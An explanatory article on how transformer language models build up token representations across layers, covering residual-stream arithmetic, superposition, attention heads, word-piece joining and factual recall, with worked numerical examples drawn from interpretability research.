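# How Language Models Build Up Information Across Layers and Turn It into a Next-Token Prediction

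## What each layer adds to a token's vector

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, usually of thirty thousand to a few hundred thousand entries. To produce text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Almost all large language models are transformers, which pass the tokens through a stack of layers with the same design but different learned weights.

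Inside a transformer, each token has its own vector, a list of numbers that may be a few hundred entries long in a small model and more than ten thousand in a large one. Each layer changes this vector. At the first layer it encodes little more than the identity of the token at that position, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. After the last layer, a single multiplication by a fixed matrix is enough to get a prediction of the next token. Researchers can only partly explain what the layers add, in what order, and at what point the next token becomes recognisable in the vector.

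### From embedding to prediction

To process the text "She unlocked the", a language model first looks up each token's vector in an embedding matrix, $W_E$, which stores one vector for each vocabulary entry. The vector for the last token, "the", becomes its starting value, $h_0$. This value is the same in every sentence that contains "the", except that some models, including GPT-2, also add a vector for the token's position in the text. $h_0$ does not yet contain any information about the words "She unlocked".

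Each layer then adds to this vector in two ways. Its attention heads bring in material from other tokens: each head gives a weight to every position up to the current one and adds a weighted mix of what those positions hold, after passing it through a matrix of its own. The MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on the current position alone. Its input weights act as a long list of patterns, one for each of its units, or neurons. Where the vector matches a pattern, the MLP layer adds a fixed output vector, larger or smaller with the strength of the match. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, layer $l$ does this:

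$$h_l = h_{l-1} + \text{attn}_l + \text{mlp}_l$$

The heads compute $\text{attn}_l$ from the previous layer's vectors at this position and earlier ones. The MLP layer computes $\text{mlp}_l$ from $h_{l-1} + \text{attn}_l$, so its input includes what the heads just added. In "She unlocked the", for example, a head could copy information about "unlocked" into the vector for "the", and the MLP layer could respond to the combination by adding information that favors words for things with locks. The model rescales a copy of the vector to a standard size before each part uses it, and leaves the running vector itself unscaled.

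After the last layer, $L$, the model rescales once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary:

$$p = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(h_L))$$

The multiplication gives every token a score, called its logit, which is the dot product of the rescaled vector with that token's unembedding vector. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all, so the final values are positive and add up to one.

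*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name "residual stream" for the running vector. The paper mostly studies toy transformers with attention heads and no MLP layers. It also considers a transformer with no layers at all, which multiplies the embedding directly by the unembedding. This model can at best learn which token tends to follow which, based only on the current token. That crude guess still contributes to the output of bigger models, because the starting vector is part of the final sum. The starting vector's direct effect on the output often seems to reflect pairs that grammar alone would not predict, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

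### Splitting a score among its sources

Every step is an addition, so the final vector is the starting vector plus everything that any layer has added since:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (\text{attn}_l + \text{mlp}_l)$$

We can divide these contributions further, because an attention output is a sum over heads and an MLP output is a sum over neurons. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so a token's logit should split into one number per contribution.

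Normalisation stands in the way. RMSNorm, which many current models use, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries; the older LayerNorm subtracts the mean before it rescales. The divisor depends on the whole vector and belongs to no contribution in particular. The usual remedy is to take the divisor $s$ that the model actually computed for the text and treat it as a constant. (The learned weights that follow the division are constants anyway, and one can fold them into $W_U$.) With RMSNorm this gives, for a token $w$ with unembedding vector $u_w$,

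$$\text{logit}(w) = \frac{1}{s} \sum_c c \cdot u_w$$

where $c$ runs over all the contributions. Each term is the "direct logit attribution" of its component.

Suppose a toy model has one layer, uses RMSNorm, and has vectors with three entries. The only tokens that can follow "She unlocked the" are "door", with unembedding vector (0, 2, 2), and "dog", with (1, 1, 0). The layer adds two vectors to the starting vector, one from attention and one from the MLP.

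| | Vector | Dot product with "door" | Dot product with "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 3 |
| Attention output | (0, 3, 1) | 8 | 3 |
| MLP output | (−1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Sum | (1, 5, 1) | 12 | 6 |
| Sum divided by 3 | | 4 | 2 |

The squares of 1, 5 and 1 have a mean of 9, so the divisor is its square root, 3. Softmax turns logits of 4 and 2 into probabilities of 88% for "door" and 12% for "dog". Before division, the starting vector gives "dog" one point more than "door", the attention output gives "door" five more than "dog", and the MLP output gives "door" two more than "dog". Only these differences affect the probabilities, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The 3 points that attention gives to "dog" therefore matter only relative to the 8 it gives to "door".

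With the divisor held fixed, the split shows exactly how the actual score adds up, but it doesn't accurately predict what would happen if a component were missing. If we delete the attention output from the table, the remaining vector is (1, 2, 0). With the old divisor of 3, the gap between the two logits falls from 2 to 0.33. But a model that lacked the attention output would compute a new divisor of 1.29, and the gap would be 0.77. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the same discrepancy in GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters. For each attention head, they subtracted the head's output from the final vector, normalised again, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the fixed-divisor figure. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average size of the true effect. It fell to zero, as the algebra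 implies, in a version of the model that they had retrained to work without LayerNorm.

It also ignores indirect effects. In the toy case, the MLP layer computed its output from a vector that already contained the attention output. Without attention, the MLP layer might have added something quite different, but the table doesn't count this influence as part of attention's contribution.

A layer can remove information from the vector by adding the negative of what an earlier layer wrote. The MLP output in the table does this on a small scale when it lowers the first entry from 2 to 1. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) write in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a layer only adds to the information in the residual stream and erases nothing, which is fair as a description of the arithmetic but overlooks this kind of cancellation. Elhage and colleagues saw hints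 of it in trained models, where some neurons have output weights that point nearly opposite to their input weights, which would clear space for other uses.

### Two uses for the same vector

So far we have used the vector for "the" only to predict the next token, but attention heads at later positions also read it. If the text continues as "She unlocked the door and", the heads at "and" can use the vectors at all four earlier positions. During generation, this is the only use of the older positions, since the tokens they would predict are already in the text.

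Training shapes the vector both to predict the next token and to supply information to later positions. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) splits the training signal for a vector into three parts. One part comes from the prediction made at that position, and another comes from later predictions, through the attention heads that read the vector. The third part never passes through the vector but still affects it, because the model applies the same weights at every position. A computation that helps at one position will therefore also run at positions where it is useless.

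It is less clear how much of a vector's content serves only later positions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, describe two ways a vector could come to hold information that later positions use. Under "pre-caching", training makes the model compute things that are irrelevant to the next token but useful afterwards, while under "breadcrumbs", whatever best predicts the next token is also what later positions need. They tested this with "myopic" training, which blocks the training signal from later predictions to earlier positions. In one artificial task, the model received a series of random numbers and sometimes had to output a sum of sines of the ten preceding ones, which is far easier if each position has already computed its own sine. When such sums came up 30% of the time, an ordinary two-layer transformer reached an error of 0.003, while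 the myopic version reached 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 that comes from always answering zero. On natural language, the gap between ordinary and myopic training was small for models of about GPT-2's size but no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

Rofin and colleagues, however, found a wide gap in tiny models that they trained on simple children's stories. Myopic training raised the average loss from 2.53 to 3.29, roughly equivalent to going from choosing among 13 equally likely tokens to choosing among 27. Model size alone can't easily explain why the results differ, and the kind of text may also matter. Still, part of speech and syntactic role were about as easy to read from the myopic models' vectors as from those of ordinary models. A good deal of what later positions use would therefore probably be in the vector even under myopic training.

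### Many features in one vector

Researchers usually describe the contents of a token's vector as features, meaning properties or concepts such as "this is about a bridge" or "this word is a verb". They think of each feature as a direction in the space of possible vectors, and the dot product of the vector with that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. Because each layer adds to the vector, it can strengthen a feature by adding a positive multiple of its direction, which leaves features at right angles to that direction unchanged. The unembedding vectors are also directions in this space, so "the next token is *door*" can be a feature too.

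If all these directions had to be perpendicular, a vector with 4,096 entries would have room for only 4,096 features, which looks like too few. Elhage and colleagues point out that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so by the middle of a 50-layer model, a hundred neurons have written to the stream for every dimension in it. The leading explanation for how models fit in more features than dimensions is superposition, in which the features' directions are only nearly perpendicular, which causes some interference between them.

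In the smallest example, three features, A, B and C, lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. A vector one unit long in the direction of A gives a reading of 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and a neuron that passes on only positive values discards the false readings. If A and B are both present, they interfere with each other, and each gives a reading of 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works best when few features are active at once, as is mostly the case in text. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of a passage about the Eiffel Tower, which seldom involves quantum physics.

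In a space of thousands of dimensions, interference is much weaker. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are typically within about a degree of perpendicular, and the number of directions that can all be within a fixed tolerance of perpendicular to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In 100 dimensions, any set of 100,000 directions must include at least one pair more than five degrees off perpendicular, so the estimate Beckmann and Queloz quote, that this many can all be between 88 and 92 degrees apart, cannot be right. They call superposition a working hypothesis that later research could overturn, which seems appropriate.

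Some recent designs widen the stream. *GHC* (2026), which proposes one such design, still describes plain residual addition as the backbone of modern language models, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a model series whose residual stream consists of several parallel vectors. Each layer reads a mixture of these vectors, writes its output back to all of them, and blends them with one another. One could still split a logit in such a model, but only by holding the mixing weights fixed as well as the divisor. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) note in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. They trained a model with four streams, set two of them to zero at a time, and then restored one. Restoring one stream undid, on average, between 58% and 84% of the change in the output, depending on the pair, so the streams in that model carry much of the same information.

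### Tools for looking inside

Researchers often train a probe to find out what a vector holds. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen property, such as part of speech, from the model's internal vectors. They also use a lens, which turns an intermediate vector into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens.

Other tools change something inside the model and record how the output changes. Ablation removes a component or a direction, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average value. Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this by copying an MLP output from a run on "Paris is in" into a run on "Rome is in", which changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France". Steering adds a chosen direction to the residual stream to push the output towards a concept. In the best-known case, recounted by Beckmann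 and Queloz, Anthropic amplified a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet until the model, asked about its physical form, said it was the bridge.

Superposition makes it hard to find features by inspecting single neurons, so researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find them. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. An attribution graph shows which features feed into which others in a simplified copy of the model for one prompt.

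Researchers often combine these tools. Rofin and colleagues ablated, one at a time, the features that an SAE had found in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. For each feature, they compared the change in the next prediction with the total change in later ones. The features with the most extreme ratios of these two changes, high or low, were unusually likely to involve computer code and other formal text.

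## How attention heads write context onto a token

The starting vector for "the" in "She unlocked the" contains nothing about unlocking, so any information about unlocking that later appears at that position must come through attention heads. Once a head has written this information, we can call it an annotation, although the term isn't standard and the comparison with written notes is imperfect.

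### One head, step by step

A head multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices of its own. With $x_i$ for the rescaled residual vector at position $i$, the results are a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i \qquad k_i = W_K x_i \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

These are much shorter than the residual vector, often with 64 or 128 entries. To update position $i$, the head takes the dot product of $q_i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$. It divides each result by the square root of $d$, the number of entries, and applies softmax to get the weights:

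$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

The head then adds up the values in proportion to these weights and multiplies the sum by an output matrix, which brings it back to the length of the residual vector:

$$\text{out}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$$

A previous-token head gives most of its weight to the position just before the current one. Suppose such a head processes the text "when Michael Jordan". Its queries, keys and values have four entries, so $\sqrt{d}$ is 2, and the query at "Jordan" is (0, 2, 2, 0).

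| Token | Key | Dot product with query | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| when | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.7% | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Michael | (0, 2, 2, 0) | 8 | 4 | 93.6% | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Jordan | (0, 1, 0, 2) | 2 | 1 | 4.7% | (0, 0, 1, 0) |

The weighted sum of the values is (0.017, 0.936, 0.047, 0). Suppose also that the output matrix turns the first three entries into the directions for "the previous token was when", "the previous token was Michael" and "the previous token was Jordan". The head then adds 0.936 units of "the previous token was Michael" to the vector for "Jordan", along with 0.017 and 0.047 units of the other two directions, which represent false statements. The vector still contains "this token is Jordan", since the head only adds to it.

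The head can single out the previous position because queries and keys also carry information about position. In GPT-2, this information is part of the starting vector. Many newer models instead rotate each query and key by angles that depend on its position, a method called rotary position embedding (RoPE).

Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), describes a previous-token head as one that turns a feature X into a separate feature, prev(X), which has a different direction. If the head copied "this token is Michael" unchanged onto the next name, later layers could not tell which of the two names was at the current position.

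Queries and keys determine the weights, while values and the output matrix determine what each position contributes per unit of weight. Elhage and colleagues therefore study two combined matrices for each head, $W_Q^T W_K$ and $W_O W_V$, and they point out that this split can cause errors. In a model with a single attention layer, a head might attend from both "in" and "at" back to "keep", and raise the scores of "mind" and "bay" to complete "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Because the head writes the same information from "keep" in both cases, it also makes "keep in bay" more likely. They often saw such errors in their small models.

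### Notes that later heads read

Suppose the text continues with "when Michael Jordan spoke, Michael". In a later layer, a second head's matrices produce a high score when the current token is X and an earlier position holds the note "the previous token was X". If each unit of the note adds 6 to the score, "Jordan" scores about 5.6 at the second "Michael". The other five positions score close to zero, so "Jordan" gets about 98% of the weight. The head's value and output matrices turn "this token is Jordan" into "the next token is Jordan", and the model repeats the name.

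Elhage and colleagues named these induction heads. They found them only in models with at least two attention layers, because one head has to write information onto a token before a head in a later layer can read it. Here the first head's output changes the second head's keys. It could also change the queries or the values. When it changes the values, the two heads together act like a single head that moves information in two hops.

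In a large model the matches involve more than token identity. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to see what an attention score consists of. They first use SAEs to split the vector at each position into features. If $f_a$ are the features at the current position and $g_b$ those at an earlier one, the score (before division by $\sqrt{d}$) splits into one term for each pair, apart from whatever the SAEs fail to capture:

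$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_a \sum_b f_a^T \, W_Q^T W_K \, g_b$$

Kamath and colleagues applied this to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". At the first "Sally", several heads wrote a feature indicating that the previous token was "Aunt". Their attention scores came mainly from a "first name" feature at "Sally" paired with a "title before a name" feature at "Aunt", so these heads responded to the kind of word and perhaps to its position, which the analysis left out. At the second "Aunt", the heads that retrieved "Sally" responded partly to features for names in general and partly to features for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys in a set of heads, roughly 3–10% of the total, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and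 predicted other names typical of aunts.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found that induction heads in the early layers of the same model often match exact tokens, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. One middle-layer head, at the end of "gleam", attends to the line break after an earlier "dream", because a feature for the vowel sound at the end of the line matches a feature for "line break after that sound". The head then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. Other heads match words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle".

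### Joining the pieces of a word

Tokenizers split many words into pieces that mean little by themselves, so the model has to combine them in a process called detokenization. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) describe this in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* as the first of four stages of processing. They compared inputs that ended in a four-token word, such as "circumnavigate", with inputs that ended in unrelated tokens. At the last piece of the word, head 5 of layer 2 in Pythia 2.8B, an open model, attended most strongly to the first piece. It showed no such pattern on the unrelated tokens. Such heads are called subjoiner heads.

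A model's weights can reveal some of this without any input text. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) studied the first attention layer of GPT-2, where each vector is only a token embedding plus a position vector. They expanded the attention score into six terms, one of which compares the two tokens' embeddings. When the current token is "iens", this term in head 7 is highest for "sap" and second highest for "Al" among all 50,257 tokens, which fits "sapiens" and "Aliens". When it is "Jackson", the top three are "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

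They also tested how well this term picks out the tokens that often come just before a given token in web text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, head 7 averaged 0.88. Head 1, which has the strongest affinity between identical tokens, averaged only 0.40. Two other terms depend on position and together favour nearby tokens. On real text, head 7's average weights followed the pattern these two terms predict. Head 1 attended mostly to the current token, which the two terms do not predict.

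Neither of these studies shows that the heads' output produces the word. To test this, Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, split words that Llama 2 7B normally receives as one token and fed in the pieces. They counted a split as successful if, near the last layer, the vector at the final piece pointed in nearly the same direction as the vector for the intact word. Splitting "poor" into "po" and "or" succeeded, with a cosine similarity of 0.91 (1 means the same direction), but splitting "error" into "err" and "or" reached only 0.48.

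These two words share their last piece, so any difference at that position must come from the first piece, through attention. When Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from 0) from the "poor" run into the "error" run, the result moved towards "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, the swap closed 53% of the gap between failure and success, more than swapping any other component at any layer. The same layer also moves information between whole words, but its effect there is much smaller. For pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", the swap closed 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure.

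Three heads accounted for most of the effect, but their outputs barely resembled the embedding of the full word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.05. In pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", the heads wrote almost the same thing in both runs. Swapping the attention output closed only 1% of the gap for these pairs, while swapping the MLP output closed 53%. In this case, the attention output indicates which piece came before, and the full word is represented only after the MLP layer combines that information with the piece at the current position.

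Longer words need a few more layers. The gap was 80% closed by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words, in a 32-layer model. The middle pieces pass information along. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the vectors at all the middle positions with those from a failed run, similarity to the intact word fell by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words.

Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in twelve models. Models with RoPE reached the 80% mark within 1 to 5 layers, while those that learn a vector for each position, as GPT-2 does, took 5 to 10. They suspect that a RoPE head can pick out the preceding token in one step, but they did not test this. Their method can't cover words that a tokenizer always splits, such as rare names, because these have no single-token version to compare against.

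### Attention at different depths

Joining word pieces requires only nearby tokens, and attention in early layers is mostly local. Lad and colleagues measured how much attention each layer places on the 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 preceding tokens, and found that this strong local bias weakens with depth.

Such averages don't show how much the model depends on what its heads read. Ben Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested this dependence in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B, which have 32 layers each, and in Llemma 7B, a model trained for mathematics. At a chosen layer, they replaced the vectors of all tokens except the current one with random vectors of the same length, then ran the remaining layers as usual. A model could still answer if the current token's vector had already taken in what it needed. In a milder version, they froze the earlier tokens' vectors at the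 chosen layer, so all later layers read them as they were at that point.

| Task | Random vectors | Frozen vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cities, 194 questions | No loss in about the last 30% of layers | No loss in about the last 50% |
| Questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), 1,000 | No loss after 25–27 layers in Llama 2; some loss at every layer in Mistral and Yi | No loss from layer 20 in Llama 2, 25 in Yi and 30 in Mistral |
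| News summaries, 100 articles | No loss in Yi's top layers; clear loss in Llama 2 and Mistral | No loss from layer 20 in Llama 2 or in Yi's top layers; slight loss in Mistral |
| One-digit sums, 1,320 exercises (Llemma) | No loss only in the last 10% | No loss from layer 16 |

When Ben Artzy and Schwartz substituted random vectors at an early layer, the models answered questions about capital cities at close to chance. As they moved the substitution to later layers, accuracy rose sharply within a few layers. They also replaced the vectors for "Italy" in "What is the capital of Italy?" with those for "France" from another prompt. This changed the answer to "Paris" in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, but in the last third the models still answered "Rome".

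They conclude that models first gather information from earlier tokens and then process it internally. The capital-city results fit this well, but the arithmetic results fit only in part. When they removed attention from a chosen layer upwards, Llemma's accuracy on sums fell to chance whichever layer they started from, even though freezing the earlier tokens from layer 16 did not hurt accuracy. The upper layers must therefore still have been reading the digits, though the digits needed no further processing. A question about a capital city depends on one fact about one name, so a model can probably finish reading at an earlier layer than in a task where every token matters.

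### Punctuation as storage

A head could get the gist of a passage by attending to every word in it, or by attending to one position where heads in earlier layers have already collected that information. Commas and periods are plausible places to store it, since they follow the words they close off and have little meaning of their own.

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports a test with short stories about several characters' moods. Patching the values that heads read from the phrases before the commas, while holding the commas' own values fixed, lowered the model's performance by 38%, and patching only the values at the commas lowered it by 37%. Since a comma expresses no sentiment by itself, the information disrupted there must have come from other tokens.

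Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, trained a network to reconstruct the preceding text from the vectors of a single token. In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, reconstruction worked best from punctuation and determiners such as "the", and worst from nouns. When they deleted punctuation from the input of four models, accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and by 2.9 to 5.1 points on BABILong, where the relevant facts are scattered through a long text. These drops are weak evidence that punctuation tokens store context, because deleting punctuation also makes a text harder to parse. Removing only the articles ("a", "an", "the") made no difference to Llama 3 8B on BABILong, although determiners were among the best tokens for reconstruction.

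Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, changed the internal vectors rather than the text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a Gemma model and a DeepSeek model to judge statements from a few facts and rules, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then set to zero, one layer at a time, either the vectors at all periods and question marks or the vectors at all other positions. In 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, the punctuation vectors were both necessary and sufficient for good performance. The same was true in 1 of DeepSeek's 24 layers and in none of Gemma's.

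The GPT-2 result is less surprising than it sounds, because each prompt ends in a question mark, which is presumably where the model produces its answer. By the later layers, that position should hold nearly all the information. Periods inside the prompt make a better test. Chauhan and colleagues took the vector at the period after a sentence such as "Ben is purple", used it to replace the vector at the period after "Dave is nice" in another prompt, and asked the model whether Ben was purple. In DeepSeek, the share of answers that matched the source sentence rose from just over 20% to about 60% at layer 4, then fell. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4, while Gemma's answers barely changed. Periods seem to hold usable summaries in some models but not in others. Part of the difference could come from the fine-tuning, which changed all of GPT-2's weights but far fewer parameters in the other two models.

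### What an attention weight leaves out

A plot of attention weights doesn't fully explain what a model did, because what a head writes also depends on the vector each position contributes. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5. The weights also have to add up to one, even if no earlier token is relevant. Heads often put a lot of weight on the first token of a text, whatever it is, and Kamoda and colleagues traced this bias in GPT-2's first layer to LayerNorm.

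Heads can also attend strongly to the same token but write opposite information. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and writes a feature for plausible properties. Another group does so when they don't fit, as with "red", and writes a feature for statements that clash. An attention plot would show a strong weight on "banana" in either case. Replacing the "yellow" features with "red" ones in these heads' queries was enough to flip the answer from yes to no.

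Sometimes a head attends to a token for the information that earlier heads wrote onto it, and the word itself is irrelevant. Luger and colleagues found an example in a text about a trip to Zambia. One head attended from the "a" in "we've had a real laugh" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and wrote features for Zambia onto the "a". At "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", a later head placed a weight of 0.87 on that "a". The later head tends to link a place with one that doesn't belong with it. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell to 0.08. In 185 sentences that each listed four cities of a country and one foreign city, the head attended most from the country's name to the foreign city 98% of the time.

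A large weight doesn't show that the head is necessary, either. In the "Aunt Sally" case, Kamath and colleagues had to alter many heads at once, probably because later heads began to attend to "Sally" when earlier ones stopped. When they held the weights of all other heads fixed, altering fewer than half as many was enough. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found signs that several heads often produce a single behaviour together. They trained networks to imitate attention layers in an 18-layer model, with learned features in place of heads. When each feature could use the attention pattern of only one head, the network usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy.

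Jermyn and colleagues thought the largest open question about attention was why models attend where they do. Splitting attention scores into pairs of features answers part of that question. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, this method showed that certain heads attended to the option "1945" because of a "correct answer" feature there, but it could not fully show how the model had computed that feature. The method also explains the score of one position at a time, although each position's attention weight depends on the scores of all the others too. A position can gain weight because another position lost some, and Kamath and colleagues still had to look for such cases by hand.

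### Limits of the comparison with notes

The annotations that attention heads write onto a token are in superposition, like other features. In a head whose value vectors have 64 entries, the annotation "the previous token was Michael" has to overlap with the equivalent annotations for other words, so a later head can respond weakly to an annotation that isn't there.

Annotations also carry no labels. A phrase such as "the last token was Aunt" is a researcher's description of when a feature is active, and a later head responds to any vector that its key matrix turns into a matching key, whichever component wrote it. A single head can also write several kinds of annotation. Luger and colleagues describe an early head that joins split words, attending from "ability" to "interpret". The same head attends from one line break to an earlier one, as part of measuring the width of a line. It also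 joins the two tokens of a year, attending from "776" to "1", though in a test prompt it attended strongly for the years 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones.

Finally, later components can cancel an annotation. Elhage and colleagues saw neurons that seem to do this and some heads that may do it too. These heads attend mainly to their own position and write roughly the negative of part of what they read there.

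## How facts about a name are gathered and then fetched

To complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model has to combine the name with the relation, because the name alone also suggests songs and streaming, and "is owned by" could precede any company. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced where this happens in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, and most later work on factual recall starts from their account. They found that the early layers first add many facts about the name to the vector at its last token, "Music". Attention heads then bring the relation to the final position, "by". Heads in later layers read the vector at "Music" and add the matching attribute to the vector at "by".

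The study covered the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. For each model, it used about 1,200 sentences that the model completed correctly, so the findings describe only successful recall.

### Blocking attention between chosen positions

Their main method, attention knockout, cuts the connection between two positions in chosen layers. Before the softmax, they set the attention score from the final position to an earlier one to minus infinity in every head. The weight on the earlier position becomes zero, so the final position can't get information directly from it in those layers. If the right answer then becomes less probable, the heads in those layers were probably carrying information the model needed.

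Geva and colleagues blocked information from reaching the final position in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, since it could otherwise get through in the layers just before or after. Blocking information from the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking information from the other words lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers, so the relation seems to reach the final position before information about the name does.

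Part of the 60% reflects the models' general reliance on the first token of a text, since many of the sentences begin with the name. When the first position was not blocked, blocking the name lowered the probability by at most 40%, though the two peaks stayed in the same order. Within the name, the last token mattered most. GPT-2's prediction usually stayed the same when it could read only that token of the name, but the probability typically fell by 50–100% when it could read only an earlier one.

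Knockout tests only direct routes. Information about "Beats Music" could still move to "owned" in an early layer and from there to "by".

### What collects at the end of a name

Geva and colleagues examined what the vector at the last token of a name contains by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix and taking the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They then measured the share of these tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. In the upper layers the share was nearly 50%, far higher than at other positions. The average of the name's token embeddings gave only 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, GPT-2's top tokens included "Jr" and "senior" at layer 25 and "Hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers" at layer 35.

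Most of this enrichment comes from MLP layers. When the researchers set the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at this position in GPT-2, the share at layer 40 fell by about 88%. Doing the same to attention lowered it by less than 30%. One of the neurons that contributed most for "Beats Music" is in layer 20, and it adds a vector whose top tokens include "Apple", "iPod" and "iOS".

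The Wikipedia measure counts loose associations as well as facts. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The vector therefore holds something closer to a set of related topics than a list of true statements.

### Fetching the answer

Geva and colleagues also applied the unembedding to the output of each attention layer at the final position. They counted an "extraction" whenever the top token matched the model's eventual answer. At least one attention layer produced an extraction for 68% of the sentences with GPT-2 and 77% with GPT-J. MLP outputs matched the answer less often, for 31% and 41%.

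The heads do more than pass on whatever is strongest in the name's vector. When an attention layer in GPT-2 ranked the answer first, the answer ranked on average about 1,000th out of about 50,000 tokens in the name's vector. But the heads still need the enriched vector. Replacing the name's vectors with versions from early layers cut the extraction rate by up to half.

MLP layers do most of the enrichment, but attention heads also store some facts in their own weights. One head in GPT-2 maps the embedding of "iPod" almost directly to "Apple". In 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, at least one head had the right answer among its top ten tokens for some part of the name.

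### Selection by addition

In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that attention heads in Pythia 2.8B differ in how much they draw on the name and on the relation words. They split each head's direct logit attribution by the position it came from. What they call subject heads got at least ten times as much of their contribution to the right answer from the name as from the relation words. For relation heads the ratio was reversed, and mixed heads drew on both. This process is cruder than "fetching", which suggests that a head uses the relation to pick out one attribute.

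Subject heads often add an attribute that nobody asked for. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball". Relation heads do the opposite: after "has the capital city", they raise many cities, in much the same proportions whatever the country. MLP layers at the final position also raise many answers of the right kind. The correct answer wins because it gets support from both sides, as in this example with invented scores for "The Colosseum is in the country of":

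| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that read the name | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Heads that read the relation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Either group alone leaves a tie, but together they give "Italy" a probability of 84%.

The relation can still change how strongly a subject head attends to the name, and mixed heads often favour the right answer. Chughtai and colleagues also saw early signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

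### Newer models and other kinds of facts

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) found a similar sequence in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Early heads join the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads move attributes from there to the final position. The paper also found SAE features at the name's last token that indicate whether the model recognizes the name. One is active on "Michael Joordan" but not on "Michael Jordan".

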